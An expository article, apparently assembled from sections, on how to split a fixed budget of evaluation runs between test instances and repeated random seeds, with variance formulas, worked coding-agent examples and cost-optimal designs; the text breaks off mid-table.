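# Splitting a budget of runs between test instances and random seeds when estimating average performance

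## What is being estimated, and the two sources of chance

Many computer programs can give a different result each time they run, even on the same input. A program that plans delivery routes makes random choices as it searches for a short one. A language model picks each piece of its answer at random, with some pieces more likely than others. To find out how well such a program performs, a tester runs it on a collection of test cases and averages the scores. Chance affects that average through which cases went into the collection and how each attempt went. Since every attempt takes time or money, the tester has to decide how to use a limited number of them.

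Suppose a company wants to know how often a coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands on its own) fixes a software bug. The company can pay for 100 attempts and has thousands of old bugs on file. It could give the agent 100 different bugs once each, 50 bugs twice each, ten bugs ten times each, or one bug 100 times. Each plan estimates the agent's success rate as the share of attempts that succeeded, but the plans differ in how far that estimate is likely to be from the true rate. The problem is older than language models. *ParamILS* (2014), on a method for tuning solvers automatically, describes the same tradeoff, with the extremes being N runs on a single instance and a single run on each of N instances.

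### Instances, runs and seeds

An instance is one test case, such as a bug, an exam question, a game or a map. A run is one execution of the system on one instance, and it produces one score. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the words "task" and "trial" instead. The tester uses n instances and runs the system r times on each, for a total of N = nr runs. For example, running the system twice on each of 50 bugs means n = 50, r = 2 and N = 100. A plan with r = 1 and a fresh seed for every run is a single-run design. A benchmark is a standard collection of M instances, and the tester may use only some of them.

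A program gets its random choices from a routine that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same stream. *On the Fair Comparison of Optimization Algorithms in Different Machines* (2023) uses this fact and bases its definition of performance on the result of running a solver on an instance with a randomly drawn seed. That result is a random variable until the seed is known, after which it is fixed. "A new seed" is also shorthand for a fresh draw of everything that varies between runs, including things no seed setting controls. A trained system also has a training seed, which its developers used when they trained it and which every later test of that system shares.

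The expected score on an instance is the average the system would reach over an endless series of runs on it, each with a new seed. For a pass/fail score, this is the probability of success, which varies between instances. An example in the Anthropic guide has an agent with a 90% success rate on one task and 50% on another. The tester can't observe these rates directly and has to estimate them from a limited number of runs. Nine successes in ten runs fit a rate of 0.9, but would also be unsurprising at 0.8. Expected scores can also be defined for measures that are not pass/fail, such as the running time of a solver that always finds a correct answer but takes an unpredictable time to do so. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (2013) treats this running time on one instance as a random variable and estimates its distribution from many runs.

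Most agent benchmarks report pass@1, the average over tasks of the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers estimate it from exactly one run per task.

### Two different averages

"Average performance" can mean two quantities. The fixed-set mean is the system's expected score averaged over the benchmark's M instances. The population mean is its expected score over the wider class of instances the benchmark came from. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, calls them "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

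The fixed-set mean is the right target when only the test instances in the set matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving knowledge test whose questions are public. A learner who will face only questions from that list wants to know their expected score on it, whether or not the list is a fair sample of everything a driver might need to know.

The company with the coding agent needs the population mean because it cares about the bugs that will come in next year. Its old bugs, which are already fixed, stand in for those. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real problem reports from public software projects, is naturally read the same way. Wang argues that this is true of most language-model benchmarks, because people care about the underlying ability and seldom about the particular questions.

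The same test instances can call for different averages, depending on the purpose of the evaluation. Anthropic advises developers to turn failures that users report into test cases. If the developers want to predict how their agent will handle the next batch of reports, those cases are a sample and the population mean is the target. If they want to check before each release that the agent still handles everything it used to, the cases are a fixed set and their average is the target.

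The population of instances can be a probability distribution rather than an actual list. In *A Racing Algorithm for Configuring Metaheuristics* (2002), Birattari, Stützle and colleagues give the example of a pizza courier who repeatedly collects orders for 30 minutes, plans a short route to all the customers, and delivers the pizzas. Each round brings a new routing problem, different from all the earlier ones, which they treat as a draw from an unknown distribution over all possible instances. The courier's expected result is then an average over runs on each instance and over instances, with each instance weighted by its probability. In *Towards a theory of practice in metaheuristics design* (2006), Birattari, Zlochin and Dorigo trace this notion of a class of instances to machine learning.

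Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same idea to language models, treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. This assumption is convenient but rarely strictly true, since few benchmark builders choose their questions at random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 of the newest public problems from the programming site LeetCode. They concede that treating those problems as a random sample is an idealisation, and they report the uncertainty for both targets.

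### Standard error

The standard error of an estimate is its standard deviation over repetitions of the whole experiment. If a thousand companies followed the same plan, each with its own draw of bugs and seeds, their averages would scatter around the true value. With a reasonably large sample, about 95% of the averages would fall within 1.96 standard errors of that value.

The average of N independent scores, each with variance σ², has a standard error of σ/√N. A pass/fail score with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). If the company uses all 100 runs on one bug that the agent fixes with probability 0.9, the variance of each score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. This standard error describes the uncertainty in the agent's success rate on that one bug, not in its average success rate over all bugs.

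The target determines what changes from one repetition to the next. For the population mean, each repetition draws new instances and new seeds. For the fixed-set mean, the benchmark stays the same, so only the seeds change if the tester uses all M instances. The same average from the same data can therefore have two different standard errors, and the difference matters a good deal when the tester already uses every instance of a benchmark.

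Even if a system always gives the same answers, its estimated average is uncertain because the test questions are a random sample. Wang imagines two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52, and supposes that each would repeat its answers exactly if run again. If a model can answer half of the questions in the population, the number it gets right in a random set of 100 still has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. A lead of two questions is therefore no evidence that the second model is better on the population, though it did better on those 100 questions.

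### How the variance divides

Let Y be the score from one run on one randomly chosen instance i. Write μ_i for the expected score on that instance and μ for the population mean. The distance between Y and μ splits into two parts:

Y − μ = (μ_i − μ) + (Y − μ_i)

The part μ_i − μ is the luck of the instance, which may be easier or harder than average. The part Y − μ_i is the luck of the run. Square both sides and average over all instances and runs. The product of the two parts drops out, because on any given instance the runs fall above and below μ_i in a way that averages to zero. What remains is the law of total variance:

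Var(Y) = Var(μ_i) + average of Var(Y | i) = σ_B² + σ_W²

The variance of a single score is the sum of the between-instance variance, σ_B², and the within-instance variance, σ_W². The between-instance variance is the variance of expected scores across instances, so it is zero if the system has the same expected score on every instance. The within-instance variance is the variance between runs on the same instance, averaged over instances. It is zero if the system always gets the same score when it repeats an instance.

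Suppose the agent fixes half of all bugs with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Its population mean is 0.6. Every bug's expected score is 0.3 away from that mean, so σ_B² = 0.3² = 0.09. A run on an easy bug has variance 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and a run on a hard bug has variance 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which average to σ_W² = 0.15. The total variance is 0.24. The share due to differences between instances, 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, is the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is also the correlation between the scores of two runs on the same randomly chosen bug.

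The total of 0.24 equals 0.6 × 0.4, and this is no accident. For pass/fail scores the total variance is always p(1 − p), where p is the overall mean, however unequal the instances are. To see why, write p_i for the success probability on instance i. The within-instance variance is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which equals p minus the average of p_i². The between-instance variance is the average of p_i² minus p². When the two are added, the average of p_i² cancels and p − p² is left. Three agents with the same mean of 0.6 can thus have the same total variance for very different reasons:

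| Success probabilities | σ_B² | σ_W² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every bug | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 on half the bugs, 0.3 on the other half | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 1 on 60% of the bugs, 0 on the rest | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |

A tester who runs each of the three agents once on each of 100 random bugs will see about 60 passes and 40 failures for every agent. Only repeated runs on the same bug would show how the agents differ. Zhou and colleagues ran each problem five times, and on average their models passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of problems. That is much closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top.

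The variance formula p(1 − p) holds only for pass/fail scores. For tour lengths, game scores or partial credit, the mean does not determine the variance, so the tester has to compute it from the scores. Miller criticises the technical report on Llama 3, Meta's language model, for using the pass/fail formula on fractional scores as well, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

Authors have not agreed on names for the two variances:

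| Source | σ_B² | σ_W² |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | data variance | prediction variance |
| Miller | variance of the conditional mean | mean conditional variance |
| Zhou and colleagues | epistemic | aleatoric |
| NIST | between-question | within-question |

### Where the randomness within an instance comes from

A heuristic solver deliberately tries random moves because a fixed search order can get stuck, and a lucky early move may lead to a much better solution.

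Language models produce text in small units called tokens, drawing each one at random from a list of weighted candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely candidate. At temperature zero the model always takes the top candidate, so σ_W² is zero. Miller warns against turning the temperature down to eliminate σ_W², using an example in which the variance moves between instances. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then σ_B² = 1/12 and σ_W² = 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so each success probability becomes 0 or 1. Now σ_W² = 0 and σ_B² = 1/4. The mean is still 1/2 and the total variance is still 1/4.

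Changing the temperature may also change the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. With one of the two agent programs they tried, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. A tester who lowers the temperature to get a steadier number may in effect be estimating the performance of a different system.

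Runs can also differ at temperature zero. In the same experiment, another model, Qwen3-32B, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks on different passes through the benchmark at that setting. Part of the cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of a sum. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change that order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two candidate tokens are almost tied, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model then builds the rest of its answer on a different token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy without any sampling varied with the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size, and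 that the variation nearly vanished with higher-precision arithmetic. Setting a seed does not remove these numerical differences because it controls only the random sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes.

An agent's run can also fail because of a fault in its environment. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traces many of these failures to strict memory limits, under which a momentary spike in memory use was enough to kill a run that might otherwise have succeeded. Such crashes affect only some runs, so they add to σ_W².

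The same experiments found a gap of 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous allowance of computing resources. A fixed memory limit applies to every run and changes the expected scores themselves, so repeating runs under one limit would not reveal its effect. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory allowances in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Scores from the two versions estimate different means, so the maintainers treat the change as requiring fresh runs.

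## Why one run per instance gives the smallest error

If every run takes the same resources, running the system once on each of N different instances gives the most accurate estimate of the population mean. A run on a new instance averages out as much of the randomness between runs as a repeat on the same instance would, and it also averages out some of the variation between instances.

### The variance of the average

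Suppose the tester picks n instances at random from the population and runs the system r times on each. Write Y_ij for the score of run j on instance i, and Ȳ for the average of all N = nr scores. Each score misses the population mean μ by the luck of the instance plus the luck of the run, so the average misses it by the average of each:

Ȳ − μ = (1/n) Σ_i (μ_i − μ) + (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j (Y_ij − μ_i)

Both sums average to zero over many repetitions of the experiment, so the estimate is unbiased for any r, including r = 1. The plans differ only in how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next.

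The first sum averages n independent draws of instance luck, each with variance σ_B², so it contributes σ_B²/n. Extra runs on an instance add nothing here, because they all share the same μ_i. The second sum averages N independent draws of run luck and contributes σ_W²/N. As with a single score, the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

Var(Ȳ) = σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nr)

With a fixed budget, n = N/r, and the formula becomes

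Var(Ȳ) = (rσ_B² + σ_W²)/N

The within-instance part, σ_W²/N, is the same for every plan. The between-instance part, rσ_B²/N, grows in proportion to r, so the variance is smallest at r = 1. If the system has the same expected score on every instance, σ_B² is zero and all plans have the same variance.

### One hundred runs on bugs

The coding agent that fixes half of all bugs with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3 has σ_B² = 0.09 and σ_W² = 0.15. For a budget of 100 runs, the formula gives:

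| Plan (bugs × runs) | Variance from bugs | Variance from runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.0009 | 0.0015 | 0.049 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 | 0.057 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.0045 | 0.0015 | 0.077 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.0090 | 0.0015 | 0.102 |
| 1 × 100 | 0.0900 | 0.0015 | 0.302 |

About a third of the time, a random sample of ten bugs will include at least seven easy bugs or at least seven hard ones. If seven are easy and three are hard, the agent's expected score is 0.72, well above its true mean of 0.6, and more runs on those ten bugs would only bring the estimate closer to 0.72. With 100 random bugs, a split of 70 to 30 or worse occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 samples.

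If the bug is easy, the runs estimate the agent's success rate on that one bug with a standard error of 0.03, which is a tenth of the standard error in the last row.

### Unequal numbers of runs

A plan need not give every instance the same number of runs. If instance i gets r_i runs, and these numbers add up to N, the luck of that instance enters the average with weight r_i/N. The variance is then

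Var(Ȳ) = σ_B² Σr_i²/N² + σ_W²/N

Each r_i is a whole number of at least 1, so r_i² is at least r_i, with equality only when r_i = 1. The sum Σr_i² is therefore at least N, and it equals N only if every instance gets exactly one run. One run per instance therefore gives a smaller error than any other split, even or uneven.

By the same formula, an even split gives a smaller error when repeats are unavoidable. Suppose the company has only 30 bugs for its 100 runs. Running ten of them four times and the other 20 three times gives a standard error of 0.068. Running one bug 71 times and the others once each gives 0.217. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* (2019) uses the near-even split when instances are limited.

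Weighting the instances differently can't give a plan with repeats a lower variance than the single-run design. Suppose the tester averages the runs on each instance and then combines those averages with any weights w_i that add up to 1. The variance is σ_B² Σw_i² + σ_W² Σ(w_i²/r_i). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the first sum is at least 1/n and the second is at least 1/N. Since n is at most N, the variance is at least (σ_B² + σ_W²)/N, which is the variance of the single-run design.

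All of this assumes that the tester chooses the number of runs for each bug in advance. Suppose the company gives the agent a second attempt at each bug it fails to fix the first time, and reports the share of all attempts that succeeded. Hard bugs would get more attempts than easy ones, so with many bugs, the agent whose true mean is 0.6 would score about 0.54.

### The design effect

Another way to write the variance separates the price of repetition from everything else:

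Var(Ȳ) = (σ_B² + σ_W²)/N × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance of the single-run design. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which depends on the number of runs per instance and on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between instances. The name comes from survey statistics, where the same problem arises when interviewers question several people in one household.

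For the coding agent, ρ is 0.375, so five runs per bug give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.375 = 2.5. A hundred runs on 20 bugs give only the accuracy of 100/2.5 = 40 single runs on different bugs. To match the accuracy of 100 single runs, the company would need 250 runs, five on each of 50 bugs. With ten runs per bug, the design effect is 4.375, and 100 runs give the accuracy of about 23 single runs.

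For other agents with the same mean of 0.6, the loss of precision could be larger or smaller. An agent that fixes every bug with probability 0.6 has ρ = 0, so repeating runs doesn't increase the error, and the standard error is 0.049 under any plan. An agent that always fixes 60% of the bugs and never fixes the rest has ρ = 1, so repeated runs add no information, and the 20 × 5 plan has a standard error of 0.110. Under the single-run design, all three agents have a standard error of 0.049. The tester doesn't need to know ρ to choose that design, or to work out how accurate it will be for a pass/fail score.

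### What the result depends on

The instances have to be independent draws from the class the tester cares about. If the company takes its 100 bugs from only five software projects, bugs from the same project may be hard for the same reason, and the variance due to the choice of bugs will then fall more slowly than σ_B²/n. If the bugs come from the wrong class, the runs estimate the wrong mean, however they are divided. The agent probably does better on bugs that its developers used to tune it than on new ones, so those bugs are not a fair sample either. Birattari and colleagues consider it particularly important to keep tuning instances clearly separate from test instances. In the *ParamILS* experiments, half of each benchmark was used only for testing.

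Each run also needs a fresh seed. If every run uses the same seed, and that seed happens to give unusually good results on many instances, the average will be too high however many instances are tested. Sharing one training seed across runs has the same effect.

Comparing plans at a fixed N makes sense only if a run costs the same on a new instance as on an old one. Preparing a new instance can cost far more than another run on an existing one, and then the same money buys more runs under a plan with repeats. Zhou and colleagues include both costs in the formula and recover the rule r = 1 when preparing instances costs nothing. One run per instance also requires at least N instances. A tester who has used every instance in a benchmark can spend the remaining runs only on repeats.

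The last condition is that the target is a mean. A proportion, such as the share of runs that finish within five seconds, is the mean of a pass/fail score, so one run per instance is also best for estimating it. Calculating a mean running time requires a rule for runs that reach the time limit without finishing, and *ParamILS* counts each as ten times the limit.

The result does not cover quantities that depend on several runs of the same instance, such as the probability that an agent fixes a random bug on both of two attempts. This probability is the average of p_i². It is 0.36 for the agent with a 0.6 chance on every bug, 0.45 for the agent with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, and 0.6 for the agent that always fixes the same 60% of the bugs. All three agents have the same mean, so they can't be distinguished by running each bug once.

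### The standard error from single runs

It may seem that a tester who runs each instance only once has no way to measure the uncertainty. For the population mean, the n scores are enough. Each is an independent draw with variance σ_B² + σ_W², so their spread already reflects both kinds of luck. The tester computes the sample variance,

s² = Σ(Y_i − Ȳ)²/(n − 1)

and the standard error is s/√n. If the agent fixes 60 bugs out of 100, s² is 0.242 and the standard error is 0.049, in line with the theory.

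A tester can't tell from the scores how much of s² comes from each source, because the three agents with a mean of 0.6 would all have about the same s². The estimate of σ_W² that Zhou and colleagues use has r − 1 in the denominator, so it is undefined for r = 1. A tester therefore needs some repeated runs to estimate how much the score would change in a second pass over the same 100 bugs. The standard error of such a pass is 0.039 for the agent with chances of 0.9 and 0.3, 0.049 for the agent with a 0.6 chance on every bug, and zero for the agent that never varies.

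Repeated runs make it easier to get the standard error wrong. The correct method is to average the runs on each instance, compute the sample variance of those n averages, divide by n and take the square root. A tester who instead treats all N scores as independent understates the variance by a factor equal to the design effect. For ten runs on each of ten bugs, this mistake gives a standard error of about 0.049 when the true one is 0.102. A nominal 95% interval, extending 1.96 of the mistaken standard errors either side of the average, would contain the population mean only about 65% of the time.

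Campelo and Wanner (2019), in *Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms*, call this mistake pseudoreplication, meaning counting related observations as if they were independent. They argue that the effective sample size is the number of instances. That is the right count for a statistical test about the whole class, but it somewhat understates the information in the data unless ρ = 1. The 100 runs on ten bugs, for example, give about as much information as 23 single runs on different bugs.

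### From thirty runs to one

The result became known through research on metaheuristics, general-purpose search methods that users can adapt to problems such as routing or timetabling. Most metaheuristics make random choices. Campelo and Wanner describe the standard approach as using as many instances as the computing budget allowed and running the algorithm an arbitrary number of times on each, usually 30 or 50.

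Mauro Birattari examined this question in a 2004 technical report whose title ends "how many instances, how many runs?" Later papers cite the report for the finding that N runs estimate mean performance across a class of instances most accurately when each run uses a different instance. *On Performance Estimation in Automatic Algorithm Configuration* adds that his analysis assumes an unlimited supply of instances.

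*Tuning Metaheuristics* (Birattari, 2009; first published in 2005) treats tuning, the search for parameter settings that make a metaheuristic work well, as a machine-learning problem. When the book first came out, most people still tuned by hand and by rules of thumb. Wasted runs matter more in tuning because the tester has to estimate the performance of many settings.

Other researchers on heuristic algorithms soon adopted the rule. In *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues call one run per instance the "unreplicated" design and prefer it whenever the total number of runs is fixed. In one example, they compare many versions of a search method for colouring graphs (giving linked points different colours, with as few colours as possible) by running each version once on each of 30 graphs.

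*ParamILS* builds the rule into an automatic tuning procedure. The procedure works through a list of pairs, each consisting of an instance and a random seed. It draws instances at random without replacement until it has used the whole training set, then goes through the set again in a new random order with new seeds. It therefore repeats an instance only when it makes more runs than there are training instances.

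Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown used one run per instance in a much larger experiment, reported in *Tradeoffs in the Empirical Evaluation of Competing Algorithm Designs*. They took three solvers for hard logic and optimisation problems and tried 1,000 parameter settings on each of six sets of instances, running each setting once on each instance. They chose single runs because this minimises variance, citing Birattari. The larger sets had about 2,000 instances and required about two million runs each. The old custom of 30 runs per instance would have raised that to 60 million.

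*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. It studies how well coding agents cope when a software project is rewritten without changing what it does. For each original task, the agent gets one run on each of 20 rewritten versions, and each run starts in a new, isolated environment so that nothing carries over from earlier runs. The paper also considers using fewer versions with several runs on each, and concludes that one run per version gives the lowest variance for a fixed number of runs. Here an "instance" is one rewritten version, and the population is all the versions of the same task that the rewriting method could produce.

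*Position* (2025), which argues that AI evaluations need a theory of capability, recommends asking a language model each question in at least three different phrasings when the budget is too small for the whole dataset. It advises against sampling several answers to the same phrasing, on the grounds that the random variation between answers averages out as the number of questions grows. The advice is sound, but the effect of variation between questions shrinks at the same rate. A stronger reason is that repeated answers use up runs that could have gone to new questions.

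### What single runs leave unknown

Campelo and Wanner accept Birattari's result but object that it concerns only the mean across a class of instances. A single run per instance gives very little information about how an algorithm behaves on any particular instance.

One run reveals little about an individual bug. If the coding agent with success rates of 0.9 on easy bugs and 0.3 on hard ones fixes a bug on its only attempt, the probability that the bug is easy is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%. A developer trying to find the hard bugs would misclassify about a quarter of the bugs the agent fixed. Ten runs on a bug would identify its kind correctly about 99% of the time.

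Repeated runs can also matter to someone choosing an algorithm for one particular problem. Chiarandini and colleagues ran two graph-colouring methods 30 times on the same graph. One method had the better average but varied much more from run to run, and they note that a user might reasonably prefer the more predictable method.

None of this is an argument against using single runs to estimate the population mean. Campelo and Wanner themselves hold that, in the vast majority of cases, comparisons of algorithms should be about the class of problems, not individual instances. They criticise the habit of running a separate statistical test on each instance and then counting wins and losses.

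They also complain that Birattari's analysis doesn't address how many runs an experiment needs. For a single average, the tester can choose a target standard error and calculate the number from the variance formula. If the company wants a standard error of 0.02 for an agent with a mean of about 0.6, it needs 0.24/0.02² = 600 bugs with one run each. With only 300 bugs, it would need five runs on each to reach the same accuracy, or 1,500 runs in total.

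## When repeated runs on the same instance are worth their cost

One run per instance gives the best estimate of the population mean if new instances take no work to prepare, but preparing them often does take work. Before the company can use an old bug as a test case, its engineers have to restore the project to the state it was in at the time, build an environment where it runs, and write tests that accept a correct fix and reject a wrong one. After that, another attempt at the same bug takes only the agent's time.

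### The cost of a new instance

Write c_I for the cost of preparing one instance and c_R for the cost of one run. Running the system r times on each of n instances then costs

C = n(c_I + r c_R)

With a fixed budget C, the number of instances is n = C/(c_I + r c_R). Putting this into the variance σ_B²/n + σ_W²/(nr) gives

Var(Ȳ) = (σ_B² + σ_W²/r)(c_I + r c_R)/C

Multiplying out the brackets produces four terms. Two of them, c_I σ_B² and c_R σ_W², don't depend on r. The term r c_R σ_B² grows with r, because repeats use up money that could have bought new instances. The term c_I σ_W²/r shrinks, because each instance the tester has paid for yields more runs. The total is smallest when these last two terms are equal, which happens at

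r* = √(c_I σ_W² / (c_R σ_B²))

The number of runs per instance must be a whole number, and moving from r to r + 1 runs reduces the variance only if r*² is greater than r(r + 1). A second run is therefore worthwhile once c_I/c_R exceeds 2σ_B²/σ_W². For the coding agent with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, σ_B² is 0.09 and σ_W² is 0.15, so two runs per bug are better than one if preparing a bug costs more than 1.2 times as much as one run.

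Suppose that preparing a bug costs as much as 15 runs. Then r* = √(15 × 0.15/0.09) = 5. A budget worth 1,000 runs buys the following plans:

| Runs per bug | Bugs | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 62 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 58 | 116 | 0.053 |
| 3 | 55 | 165 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 0.051 |
| 20 | 28 | 560 | 0.059 |

The company loses only 12 of its 62 bugs by going from one run per bug to five, and it gets four times as many runs.

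The same r* minimises the budget needed to reach a given standard error. The company can reach a standard error of 0.02 by running 600 bugs once each or 300 bugs five times each. If preparing bugs takes none of the budget, the first plan is better because it uses 600 runs instead of 1,500. If preparing each bug takes as much of the budget as 15 runs, the second plan is better because it uses the equivalent of 6,000 runs instead of 9,600.

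The formula comes from survey sampling. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, take it from William Cochran's 1977 textbook and apply it to household surveys in developing countries. There the "instance" is a small census area, and the "run" is an interview with one woman who lives in it. Surveyors have to travel to each area and list all its households before they can choose whom to interview, so a new area costs far more than another interview. Aliaga and Ren write the formula in terms of the intraclass correlation:

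r* = √((c_I/c_R) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Across 48 surveys, the average ρ was 0.06. If a new area costs as much as 20 interviews, the best plan is about 18 interviews per area. Women in the same area are only slightly more alike than women in general, so the eighteenth interview still adds a lot of information. Two runs on the same bug are usually much more alike than two women in the same area. At the same cost ratio, the best plan is about six runs per bug for the coding agent with ρ = 0.375 and about two for an agent with ρ = 0.8.

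The tester doesn't have to find r* exactly. In two of the eight surveys that Aliaga and Ren examined in detail, Ethiopia's and Haiti's, the surveyors had interviewed more than twice the optimal number of women per area, which raised the standard error by 9% and 11%. In the other six, the increase was below 5%. In general, if the tester uses x times the optimal number of runs per instance, the variance rises by a factor of at most (2 + x + 1/x)/4, whatever the costs and variances. Using half or double the optimum therefore raises the standard error by at most about 6%.

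Which costs count as setup costs depends on what the tester already has. Fixed costs, such as writing the software that launches the agent, do not affect r*. For an existing public benchmark, c_I is close to zero, so one run per instance is again the best plan as long as there are enough instances. c_I may still be slightly above zero because a server can process a long question once and then generate several answers to it, which makes the first answer cost more than the others.

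Testing several systems on the same instances also spreads the cost of preparing them. If the company will test K agents on the same bugs, the preparation cost per agent falls to c_I/K for each bug. With a setup cost of 15 runs, the best plan is five runs per bug for one agent, three runs per agent on each bug for three similar agents, and one for 15. A benchmark that many people will use should therefore spend its budget on more instances, even when they are expensive to make.

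### Estimating the two variances

The formula for r* requires σ_W² and σ_B², which the tester seldom knows in advance. The tester can estimate both from a small pilot experiment with at least two runs per instance. The standard method is a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the spread within instances with the spread between them.

Write Ȳ_i for the average of the r runs on instance i. The estimate of the within-instance variance is the sample variance of the runs on each instance, averaged over the n instances:

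σ̂_W² = Σ_i Σ_j (Y_ij − Ȳ_i)² / (n(r − 1))

It is tempting to estimate σ_B² by the sample variance of the instance averages, Σ(Ȳ_i − Ȳ)²/(n − 1), but that is too large. Each Ȳ_i differs from the true expected score by the average luck of r runs, which has variance σ_W²/r. The averages would therefore differ even if all the instances were equally hard. Subtracting the excess gives an unbiased estimate:

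σ̂_B² = Σ_i (Ȳ_i − Ȳ)² / (n − 1) − σ̂_W²/r

Suppose the company runs the agent twice on each of 40 bugs. The agent fixes 18 bugs both times, 12 once and 10 never. For a pass/fail score with two runs, σ̂_W² is half the share of bugs with mixed results, or 0.5 × 12/40 = 0.15. Each bug's average score is 1, 0.5 or 0, and the sample variance of the 40 averages is 0.169. Subtracting 0.15/2 gives σ̂_B² = 0.094. With a setup cost of 15 runs, r* is 4.9, so the company should use five runs per bug.

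Preparing 40 bugs and running each twice uses 680 of the budget of 1,000. Three more runs on each of those bugs use 120, and the remaining 200 covers ten new bugs with five runs each. The company ends up with 50 bugs and 250 runs, as it would have if it had known the variances from the start, so the pilot wastes nothing. If the pilot had indicated that one run per bug was best, the company would have needed the second run on each of the 40 bugs only to learn that.

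The pilot's estimates of the two variances are rough, each with a standard error of about 0.036. When one is too high, the other tends to be too low, because their sum is close to p(1 − p). An error of that size would move r* to somewhere between 3.7 and 7.2 but raise the final standard error by less than 2%.

Leaving out the subtraction would do little harm in this example, only changing the plan from five runs to four. It does much more harm when instances differ only slightly, and adding instances doesn't help, because the excess σ_W²/r depends only on r. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using 1,000 recorded answers per model and problem to establish the true variances. The test measured the difference between two models' scores, which varies little from problem to problem. With five answers per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the between-problem variance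 was off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

Wang's code divides by r, the default in the Python library NumPy, rather than r − 1 when it computes the variance within a question. The correct amount to subtract is therefore that variance divided by r − 1, not r.

The estimate of σ_B² can be negative, although a true variance cannot. In a pilot with ten bugs and two runs each, the agent might fix two bugs twice, seven once and one never. The averages then have a sample variance of 0.081, the amount subtracted is 0.175, and σ̂_B² is −0.094. We should expect negative estimates in some pilots if the instances are about equally hard. When the true σ_B² is zero, an unbiased estimate averages zero across pilots, so positive estimates in some pilots must be balanced by negative ones in others.

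Setting a negative estimate of σ_B² to zero is reasonable in a report but dangerous in the formula for r*, because r* becomes infinite and the whole budget would go on one instance. Aliaga and Ren advise interviewing everyone in the area when ρ is zero or negative, but the number of runs on an instance has no such limit. It is safer to use the largest value of σ_B² that is plausible given the pilot. If the true value is smaller, the tester will use more instances than necessary, whereas wrongly assuming zero may give a result that describes a single unrepresentative bug.

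Earlier data can replace a pilot. Aliaga and Ren estimate ρ from the design effect of each country's previous survey, using ρ = (D − 1)/(r − 1), where D is the design effect and r is the number of interviews per area. In Cambodia, D was about 1.8 with 33 women per area, so ρ was 0.8/32 = 0.025. With a cost ratio of 10, the optimum is 20 women per area.

For language models, Wang's results give a starting guess for r*. The success rates of questions, pooled over models of similar accuracy, closely follow a U-shaped beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the mean accuracy. Under this distribution, exactly half of the total variance lies between questions, so ρ = 1/2 and the formula reduces to r* = √(c_I/c_R). This is about four when a new question costs as much as 15 runs. The guess is probably too high for strong models, whose success rates Wang found to be more concentrated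 near 0 and 1.

Variances estimated at one setting may not hold at another. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang compared pairs of models at two temperatures. Differences between questions made up most of the variance at a temperature of 0.2, and differences between runs made up most of it at 0.8, although the total hardly changed. A pilot should therefore use the same settings as the main experiment.

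### Targets that require repeated runs

So far the goal has been to estimate the population mean, and repeated runs have been a way to save money. Some other quantities can't be estimated without them.

One such target is reliability. A company that lets an agent work unsupervised may want to know how often it would succeed on all of k attempts at the same task. If p_i is the success rate on task i, this is the average of p_i^k. Developers who can check answers automatically may care more about pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The three agents with a mean success rate of 0.6 have very different values for five attempts:

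| Success probabilities | All five succeed | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on every bug | 0.08 | 0.99 |
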